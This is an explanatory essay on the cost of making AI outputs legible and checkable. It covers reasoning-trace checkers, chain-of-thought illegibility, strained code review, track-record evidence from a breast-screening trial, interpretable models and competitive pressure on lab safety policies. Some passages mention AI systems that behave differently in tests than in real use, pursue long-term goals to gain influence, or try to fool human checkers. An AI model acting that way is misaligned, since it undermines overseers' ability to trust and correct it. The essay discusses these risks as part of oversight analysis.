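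The weak checker scored 0.83 on planted errors in GPT-OSS-120B's traces but only 0.47 on the model's real mistakes. The score combines precision with the share of errors caught. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, the checker scored 0.90 on planted errors and 0.85 on real mistakes. A developer who tested the checker only on planted errors in GPT-OSS-120B's traces would have greatly overestimated how well it detects real mistakes.

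On the science questions, transfer utility no longer predicted how well the checkers did once the researchers controlled for length. As with the verifier that struggled with physics, the weak models probably lacked the knowledge to check the facts, and a clearer trace can't supply that knowledge.

Reward models did not give higher scores to legible traces either. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlation between three reward models' scores and transfer utility ranged from about −0.09 to 0.02. These results give developers little reason to expect that training on such scores will improve legibility. Legibility may still be compatible with accuracy, and Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewarding it directly to find out.

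### Unreadable reasoning from a misconfigured host

Jose (2025) examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often filled their reasoning with nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters, then returned to clear prose in the final answer. This happened more on harder questions. Claude models produced more legible reasoning. When Jose cut off the reasoning where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the models were using text that people couldn't read.

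The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and rarely seen anything like this. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again on the same 100 science questions, with three answers to each, but sent the requests to a different company that hosts the model. GPT-4o again scored the traces, giving higher scores to less legible ones:

| | Original host | Host in the rerun |
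|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20–29% | None |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The second row gives a range because the paper's figure differs from nostalgebraist's recount of the data. No trace in the rerun scored above 5. On the questions where the original traces had been worst, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the original host and 48% with the new one. Both hosts appeared to run the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the gap. Most likely, the original host had set the model up badly, which damaged both its reasoning and its answers.

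Jose found this convincing and replied that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He regretted not testing the hosts' versions for capability before trusting their output. He still thought the experiment with shortened reasoning was interesting and that the results for QwQ might depend less on the host, though he wasn't confident about this.

The rerun covered only R1, so it neither confirms nor refutes the results for the other 13 models. It also does not show that reasoning always stays readable, and nostalgebraist acknowledges that OpenAI's o3 typically becomes unintelligible on questions of this kind.

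A legibility tax is the difference in accuracy between illegible reasoning and the best legible reasoning the model could have produced instead. The 53% drop, even if it holds up, doesn't measure this, because Jose compared illegible reasoning with no further reasoning, and a model stopped halfway will often do worse whatever it was writing. One could estimate the tax by sampling many traces for each question, keeping only the readable ones, and comparing accuracy. Jose tried something similar with 100 traces for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although more legible traces were correct more often on some questions and less often on others. That experiment may have the same problem with hosts.

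The rerun can't measure the accuracy lost to legibility either. The more legible version of R1 was also more accurate, but this was probably because its host had configured it correctly. Anyone who compares models through outside hosts should name the host and first check that the model reaches its known scores there.

### The time people spend checking

Leike's measure counts computing but not the reviewer's time, which may be the larger expense. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in.

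Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use itself caused about a 1.5-fold rise. The company's total grew 3.1-fold because it also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

Reviewers coped by looking less closely. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 1,000 pull requests the company used to handle:

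| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

The company saw no obvious fall in quality. Developers undid changes no more often than before, and they were not unusually likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change went in. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't show that the unreviewed code was sound, because these measures miss security holes, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and placed no limit on spending, so other companies may have a different experience.

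Public projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed them. Human review fell most sharply among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI can't be the whole explanation, because their rate was already low in early 2024.

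Legible code could relieve this pressure if it took less time to review. Let *m* be the minutes a reviewer spends on each output, *p* the share of outputs that are correct and *t* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts. Then

reviewing time per correct output accepted = *m* / (*pt*)

For the two maths models, *p* is 60% for the legible one and 80% for the other. If *t* is the same for both, the legible model saves reviewers time overall when its solutions take less than three quarters (60/80) as long to check. That saving would make up for the lost accuracy as long as wrong answers are no larger a share of the solutions reviewers accept from the legible model than from the other. Kirchner and colleagues found that people took less time to judge the legible solutions.

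Computing and reviewing time can also be compared in dollars. In April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 a month per developer on its main coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. If legibility doubled that cost, it would add $19. At $100 an hour for a reviewer, the extra computing would pay for itself by saving about 12 minutes of review. The hourly rate is an assumption, but on these figures doubling the computing cost could be well worth it for work that people actually check, though it would save no reviewing time on code that nobody reviews.

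### Reporting a legibility tax

A bare statement that legibility costs 20 percentage points is nearly useless to another developer. A useful report gives at least four facts: the task, the evaluator, the baseline, and whether one model had to solve and explain in the same text. The main measurements of what legibility costs fill in these facts very differently:

| Measurement | Task | Evaluator | Baseline | Solving and explaining separated? |
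|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | School maths | People with 45 seconds per solution | Model trained only for correct answers | No |
| Kim and Lee | School maths | A small verifier, no people | The solver's own answers | Yes |
| DeepSeek-AI | Maths and coding | A count of words in one language | The same small model without the language reward | No |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Maths, science and logic | Weak models | None, since it compares different models | No |

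The factor in the last column can greatly change the measured loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee found almost no loss with a separate translator and a large loss when a single model did both jobs. Reporting only the second result would greatly overstate how much accuracy must be lost to make outputs legible.

The evaluator should have the skill, time and tools that the standard allows, and the report should specify what the evaluator judged. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility and coverage separately. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A trace containing only "the answer is 5" is easy to follow but covers almost nothing. A language model assigns both scores, so a report that uses this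 method should name that model as the evaluator.

The choice of baseline depends on whether the developer follows the checkable-only rule. Under the rule, a correct solution that reviewers can't accept has no value. Suppose they accept 95% of the legible maths model's correct solutions but only 70% of the other model's. The legible model then yields 57 usable solutions per 100 problems and the other model 56, so there is no tax. A developer who ignores the rule still gets all 80 of the other model's correct solutions, along with 20 wrong ones. A report should therefore give both accuracy before review and the share of problems that end in a correct and accepted solution.

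It should also state how much legibility the developer gained, measured by the evaluator's false acceptance and false rejection rates before and after. Even a near-zero accuracy loss, like Kim and Lee's, is hard to interpret without those rates.

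## Deciding when to accept an unexplained answer on its track record

The checkable-only rule discards every correct answer that nobody can check. The main alternative is to judge the system by its past results instead of judging each answer, and to accept uncheckable answers from a system that has been right often enough.

When nobody can tell whether an AI's outputs are correct by reading them, an evaluator can still use past outcomes to estimate what share are correct. The more harm an error does, the longer the record the evaluator needs. If a wrong answer does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting the system's answers does more good than harm only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are wrong. To claim this with 95% confidence, a developer would need 2,995 independent cases without a mistake, by the same calculation as for planted errors.

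### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defended relying on track record in medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

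London concluded that where people understand the causes of disease poorly, they should value tested accuracy above explanation. Choosing a simpler but less accurate model means some patients go undiagnosed and others have unnecessary tests. London argued that regulators should still limit even an accurate system to the specific task it was tested on, and that developers should compare it with standard care in trials before hospitals adopt it.

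In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Berman Chan (2023) replies that doctors who can't explain a decision give less effective and less respectful care, even if the AI is reliable. Chan would allow black boxes (systems whose workings nobody can follow) only for patients in desperate situations, or where the doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts much of London's point about uncertainty in medicine but argues that hospitals need explanations to allocate scarce resources fairly. Better accuracy wouldn't answer either objection, because both concern what doctors owe their patients. The objections matter more when a score places a patient low on a waiting list than when software flags a possible tumour, because a biopsy can settle whether the tumour is there, and the patient on the list has no such test.

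The comparison with lithium is also imperfect because lithium is the same substance for every patient, whereas developers update software and hospitals change the machines that supply its data. A good record therefore applies to one version of a system in one setting.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish trial MASAI provides the kind of evidence London asked for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, software gave each scan a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software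 also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

After 19 exclusions, the groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, as reported in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct negative result | 98.5% | 98.5% |
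| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They show what everyone missed, which an explanation of a single scan can't do. A mark around a shadow shows the radiologist where the software found something suspicious, but gives no information about tumours the software left unmarked.

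Randomisation makes it possible to attribute the difference to the AI. If clinics had chosen which women got AI support, they might have chosen younger women or those whose scans were easier to read. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers and the same mix of easy and difficult scans. The trial also tested radiologists using the software, so its results reflect any tendency they had to rely on it too heavily.

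The result for interval cancers is weaker than the detection result. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rise of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI support was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

By the rates in the table, radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI support and 260 without it, but the difference in interval cancers was much smaller, about 82 against 93. If the groups began with similar numbers of cancers, most of the extra cancers found with AI would not have been diagnosed within two years under standard screening. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the figures can't show how often either was the case. Chance may also explain part of the difference.

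At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports radiologists using this software, not the software alone. But the clinics still relied on unexplained outputs, because the risk score determined whether a second radiologist read the scan. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in the interim results, about 90% of scans went to a single reader and the reading workload fell by 44.3%. This only partly meets Chan's condition, because a radiologist can examine a marked area independently but has no way to confirm that a scan didn't need a second reader.

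Another clinic can't assume it will get the same benefit. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* points out that improvements depend on the AI tool and on how clinics build it into their screening.

### Whether an explainable model would do as well

The case for accepting a black box assumes that no interpretable model, meaning one whose calculation people can follow without a separate explanation, is equally accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones, mainly on structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something meaningful, such as age or income.

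One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. This simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

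But COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a long questionnaire added little accuracy, but it is weak evidence about complex machine learning. A 2018 competition on credit data is better evidence. The organisers, including the credit-scoring company FICO, asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize from FICO. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable and black-box models.

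Rudin also suggests why good simple models may be common. Many models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, even though they make different predictions. The larger and more varied this set of models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical data, so researchers have to test it case by case.

Later comparisons support a weaker version of her claim. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven interpretable models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". The interpretable models were additive, so each column contributes separately to the prediction and people can plot its effect. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review, found that neither type of model was consistently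 better, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets.

The newest systems have opened a larger gap. *TabArena* is a public benchmark of 51 datasets that rates models by how often they beat each other. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give its ratings as of October 2026. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of comparisons. From the ratings one can calculate how often each model should beat the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a leading additive model:

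| Model | Rating | Expected to beat the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 949 | 17% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 1,138 | 38% |
| EBM | 1,220 | – |
| CatBoost (a sum of many decision trees) | 1,389 | 72% |
| Kumo-Tabular (a large pretrained model) | 1,957 | 99% |

The EBM does better than random forests, which few people would call interpretable, but it almost always does worse than the best pretrained model. When *TabArena* (2025) first appeared, tuned neural networks and boosted trees led its rankings. By October 2026, pretrained models held the top ten places. Rudin's claim was more accurate for the methods of 2018 than it is for pretrained models.

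Ratings are based on how often a method wins, not by how much. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error about 21% lower than the EBM's and 17% lower than CatBoost's, so CatBoost's frequent wins were mostly small. CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 67% of classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will default, but on about 90% of tasks that involve predicting a quantity.

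An average also hides large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.701 on one dataset where XGBoost, a complex one, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree reached 0.844 on that second dataset, so the choice of interpretable model made a large difference. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. A developer who tries only one interpretable method may therefore overestimate the accuracy lost to interpretability.

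These comparisons don't show whether people can use the models to catch errors. Billa and colleagues measured interpretability by features such as the size of a tree, but a small tree may still contain a bad rule that its readers overlook. The benchmarks also don't measure how interpretability can help people correct the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, interpretable results helped them find mistakes in the data. Correcting those mistakes improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms, which made a difference of at most 1% on the same data.

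Rudin proposes banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal is more useful now that the best black boxes are often more accurate, because it lets a hospital or a court see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing an interpretable model.

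### A proven limit on the price of explanation

For clustering, the problem of sorting data points into groups, researchers have proved a limit on how much worse a solution must be if it has to be explainable. In a version called *k*-medians, one chooses *k* centres to minimise the total distance from the points to the centres of their groups. A shop that sorts its customers into five groups this way may get groups that nobody can describe simply. An explainable clustering uses a small decision tree, which can define five groups with four questions, each about one feature, such as whether the customer is over 40.

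*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) introduced the "price of explainability", the worst-case ratio between the cost of the best such tree and the cost of the best clustering of any kind. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for *k*-medians

price of explainability ≤ 1 + H(*k* − 1), where H(*k* − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)

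For five clusters, the limit is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 3.08.

They proved this by analysing a simple procedure. It starts from the best unrestricted clustering and makes random cuts, each on one feature and each separating some of the centres, until every centre is alone. To see where the sum comes from, take a point whose own centre is at distance 1, while the other four centres are at a much greater distance *D*, each in a different direction. Each cut separates one centre from the point, with a probability proportional to that centre's distance. While four distant centres remain, the chance that the next cut removes the near one is about 1/(4*D*). With three left it is about 1/(3*D*), and so on. The total chance of losing the near centre is therefore about (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1)/*D*, or 2.08/*D*. Losing it leaves the point at distance *D* from its new centre, so the procedure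 adds about 2.08 to the point's expected distance from its centre, which was originally 1. The hard part of the proof is showing that no other arrangement is worse.

For five clusters, 3.08 is the exact worst case for the random procedure, but a better procedure might always find a tree with less error than that. With many clusters, no procedure can do much better than the random one, because for some data every tree has at least about ln *k* times the error of the best clustering, and the random procedure's worst case grows at nearly the same rate.

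A worst-case limit doesn't predict the loss on a particular dataset. Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often have good explainable clusterings, so a shop might lose very little. The ratio also measures distance, which may have little to do with whether the groups are useful or the staff understand them. A developer who finds only trees with large losses hasn't ruled out one with a small loss, since finding the best tree, or even one close to it, can be computationally infeasible. Rudin describes a similar difficulty in finding the best short list of rules.

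### When a track record is enough

A track record can justify accepting unexplained answers under five conditions.

**A track record needs many similar cases.** The relevant cases may be far fewer than the outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in the Swedish trial. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant because cancers are rare.

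To rely on a track record, someone has to learn whether the system's answers were right while that system is still in use. The Swedish trial's results appeared about three years after the last woman joined, long enough for a developer to have replaced the software.

A model's track record may not hold when conditions change. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine. Its accuracy could fall at a hospital with different equipment. Acting on a prediction can also change the conditions that made it accurate. London discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital used the prediction to send them home instead,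 they would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

A good average is a weak reason to accept an unexplained answer if one mistake could cause a disaster. The AI's errors should also be compared with those people would make without it. Standard screening in the Swedish trial missed about a quarter of cancers, so the software didn't have to be perfect to be worth using.

A track record is better evidence if there is no incentive for the system to behave differently in real use than in tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars did well in official emissions tests because their software recognised the tests. An AI system that can distinguish tests from real use could earn a good record in the same way. Sellers' incentives also matter because, as Rudin observes, a mistake in a risk score can keep someone in prison for years without affecting the company that sold the score.

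Screening, lending and the ten-year bond-buying plan from earlier sections meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Breast screening | Loan decisions | Ten-year bond plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Yes, but few cancers | Yes | No |
| Outcomes seen soon | Mostly within two years | Only for approved loans | No |
| Stable conditions | Until equipment or software changes | Until the economy changes | No |
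| Bearable single errors | Yes, compared with standard screening | For the lender, but perhaps not the applicant | No |
| No incentive to behave differently | Probably, for software that only scores scans | Doubtful, since sellers and applicants both gain from a favourable score | Hard to establish |

Cancer screening comes closest to a case where a track record is enough. A clinic that uses the same software that was tested, in the same way, has good reason to accept its risk scores without an explanation. The clinic should still send a small random sample of the scans scored as low-risk to a second radiologist, so that it notices if the software starts missing more cancers.

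A lender has thousands of past cases, but they show only whether the people it approved repaid their loans, not whether the people it refused would have. A model that wrongly refuses everyone from one district could therefore keep an excellent record indefinitely. The lender could get the missing information by approving a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse and accepting the losses. Applicants may also have a legal right to reasons, which a track record can't supply. Interpretable models did as well as black boxes in the FICO competition, so a lender should try them first and accept a black box only if it proves substantially more accurate on the lender's own data.

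The bond plan has no relevant track record. An AI system might have answered 10,000 smaller economic questions correctly, but few of them would resemble a decision that changes the whole economy for a decade. A central bank could rely on the system for the parts of the plan that do build up a record, such as quarterly inflation forecasts. For the plan itself, the bank would have to either return to the checkable-only rule or commit to one small, reversible purchase at a time and judge each on reasons its own economists can follow.

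## Keeping the requirement when competitors do without it

A developer who follows the checkable-only rule throws away correct answers that a competitor can sell. If enough customers leave for the competitor, the rule may apply to very little of the AI that people use.

### Customers who can switch

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain a large alignment tax unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them. If safety measures make one company's model worse at a task than similar models from competitors, customers who care about that task have a reason to leave. Even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because a company that charges 10% more than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. Switching is especially easy for customers who reach a model through an API, a connection between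 their own software and the developer's.

Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. More people adopted its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer such measures. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

The loss on school maths is large by this standard, equivalent to about a third more computing even on optimistic assumptions. But the market argument depends on customers comparing models by performance and price and ignoring the reviewing time that legibility can save them.

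Alignment research doesn't have to win customers, and Leike thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable there. Suppose people need to find only one solution, which will work for all future systems. Then the tax matters only if it raises the cost of finding that solution above what people can pay in time. If the research would cost $1 billion without the tax and they can raise $200 billion, they can afford a tax that raises the cost 100 times, to $100 billion.

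Delay is harder to accept because, if alignment research falls behind the systems it is meant to make safe, someone has to slow the development of those systems. Leike calls this a very difficult coordination problem.

### Knowledge that people can't get at

In 2020, Paul Christiano, a co-author of *AI safety via debate*, made a broader argument about the information AI systems hold. He calls information accessible if people can obtain it, either because they can check it directly or because the simplest model that answers a question they can check also provides it. For example, people can check a simulation's predictions for tomorrow, and the same simulation may also predict next month well. He calls all other information inaccessible.

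People can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking. A model might build a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words, yet training on those predictions wouldn't teach it to describe the thoughts. Similarly, anyone can read a bank statement, but it may not establish who really controls the account.

An AI system's advice is likely to be opaque when it depends on inaccessible information that the system holds. For instance, a model might advise a central bank to stop buying bonds because of a pattern it learned from millions of records and can't put into words. Christiano compares such knowledge to intuition. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain but have little evidence except a good record of past guesses. Under the checkable-only rule, the bank would have to ignore the model's advice even if the pattern were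 real.

To show the harm this could do, Christiano imagines a company run entirely by A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on an easily measured result such as sales. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, and its research would stall. Eventually it couldn't hire and would be in trouble with regulators. Christiano worries that people who ask AI systems only about checkable quantities will lose to competitors in much the same way.

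He gives three conditions under which this becomes a safety problem:

1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't judge plans by checkable consequences alone.
2. Inaccessible information gives a competitive advantage.
3. Some AI systems can use that information to gain influence, for example because they pursue long-term goals of their own.

If only the first two conditions hold, people merely get less out of AI than they could. The third makes the situation dangerous, because systems with other goals could take resources and influence from people. It is also easier to meet than it looks. Many long-term goals would make a system dangerous, and training only has to instil one of them, whereas people who want to use AI well need access to one particular fact, whether a plan is good for them. For example, a system trained to maximise its reward over 50 minutes might go on to pursue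 reward over 50 years.

According to *Introduction to inaccessible information*, teaching a model to give true explanations probably takes more training than developing its abilities alone, so developers in a hurry are likely to deploy less accessible models.

The argument depends heavily on the second condition, and nobody has measured how large the advantage is. The imaginary company does badly because it relies only on quick measurements. The checkable-only rule is less restrictive because it also allows arguments that people can follow. For example, an engineer can often explain why some code will be hard to maintain. Christiano considers whether people could justify most important conclusions this way, but he doubts that this will last as systems improve.

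### Whether a checkable output can be powerful enough

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* about "pivotal acts", actions drastic enough to prevent anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that if people can't already perform such an act, the AI's plan for it must use facts they don't know, so they can't work out all the plan's effects. In his view, an AI whose plans in a field people could fully predict would be much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world safely.

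He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. Even if the design were correct in every detail, they wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics they haven't discovered. They could still build one and feel the air, but people can't safely try out a plan whose effects are irreversible.

Christiano replied in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calling the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also denies that safety depends on a single act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risk convincingly, and he expects them to become useful for this before they are catastrophically dangerous. *My AI Model Delta Compared To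 Christiano* identifies the ease of checking solutions as the main disagreement between its author and Christiano.

Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if people need one drastic plan and must foresee all its effects, possibly while the AI is trying to fool them. Christiano relies on experience from fields where most people want their work to be good and others have time to find the mistakes. Even in those fields, errors can survive for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one found the flaw.

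Work can also be too hard to check even when checking it is easier than producing it. If a plan would take people 1,000 hours to write and 100 to check, a reviewer with ten hours can't judge it. Once an AI can write such plans in minutes, the delay comes from the 100 hours of checking.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* revisits the dispute in light of newer models. It reports that AI models were much better than its author at security research, but as of April 2026 they did almost nothing there that the author wouldn't have understood if they had described it. A commenter replied that a plan to end the danger from AI would be far more complicated, and that people might need months or years to understand it. Machine checking avoided that problem for the Riemann proof, which came out without a readable paper, but a program can't check a plan's consequences in the same way.

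The two positions suggest that the checkable-only rule is most promising when developers can divide the work into contributions that people have time to judge. If safety requires one irreversible plan that nobody understands, developers following the rule would have to reject it, even if it would have worked.

### Two firms and a premium

The market argument can be written as a game. Two firms each decide whether to sell legible or opaque work. If both choose legible work, they earn 3 each. If only one goes opaque, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both go opaque, they earn 2 each. The table gives one firm's earnings, first as described and then with buyers paying an extra 2 to any firm that sells legible work:

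| The firm's choice | Rival legible | Rival opaque | Rival legible, with premium | Rival opaque, with premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Opaque | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Without the premium, the firm earns 1 more by going opaque, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both go opaque and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had stayed legible. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

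With the premium, a firm earns 1 more from legible work than from opaque work whatever its rival does, so both firms choose legible work and earn 5. Any premium above 1 would be enough to make them choose it, because without a premium a firm gains exactly 1 by switching to opaque work.

This assumes that buyers can recognise legible work. Suppose an opaque firm can make its work look legible at no cost, and buyers notice with probability *d*. Against a legible rival, the firm expects to earn 4 + 2(1 − *d*), compared with 5 for honest legible work. Honest work therefore earns more only if *d* is above one half, and the same is true against an opaque rival. Buyers who can't tell the difference would be paying for fluent writing, but a planted-error test would help them.

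Firms that compete year after year have another way out. Each can stay legible for as long as the other does, and go opaque permanently if the other defects. A firm that defects earns 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. It gains 1 once and then loses 1 a year. If δ is how much it values next year's earnings relative to this year's, staying legible is at least as good when

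δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ ½

Most established firms value a gain next year at much more than half of the same gain this year. But the arrangement works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and a one-year lead isn't worth much more than 1. A firm that expects a brief lead in AI to become permanent has a much stronger reason to defect.

### What laboratories did with costly promises

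The leading laboratories' public promises mostly concern catastrophic risks rather than outputs that people can check, but they are still useful evidence of what companies do when safety is costly and competitors may do without it.

OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

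Anthropic went further in February 2026. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

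Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protections. They also doubt that the company would ever have paused. Because reaching a threshold could trigger a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached one. A developer who promises to withhold opaque outputs would have a similar reason to classify them as legible.

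The old policy started from strong protections that Anthropic could relax if others fell short. The new one starts from weaker future requirements and adds stronger ones if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong measures too. This resembles the strategy of staying legible while the rival does, and it has the same weakness, which Anthropic concedes: it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

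Anthropic kept the protections it already had, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had managed these alone at reasonable cost, but that some stronger measures might be impossible without collective action. It cites a RAND report that found the highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". So the company kept the measures it could afford alone and made the most expensive ones depend on others, much as the market argument predicts.

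Nine months later, however, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back the model's training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

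Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This suggests that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down, but the evidence is weak because rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated that weekend and may also have affected the price. A six-week delay also costs a company much less than an open-ended pause. Because the delay was voluntary, competitors can't count on Anthropic to do the same next time.

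### Making legibility pay

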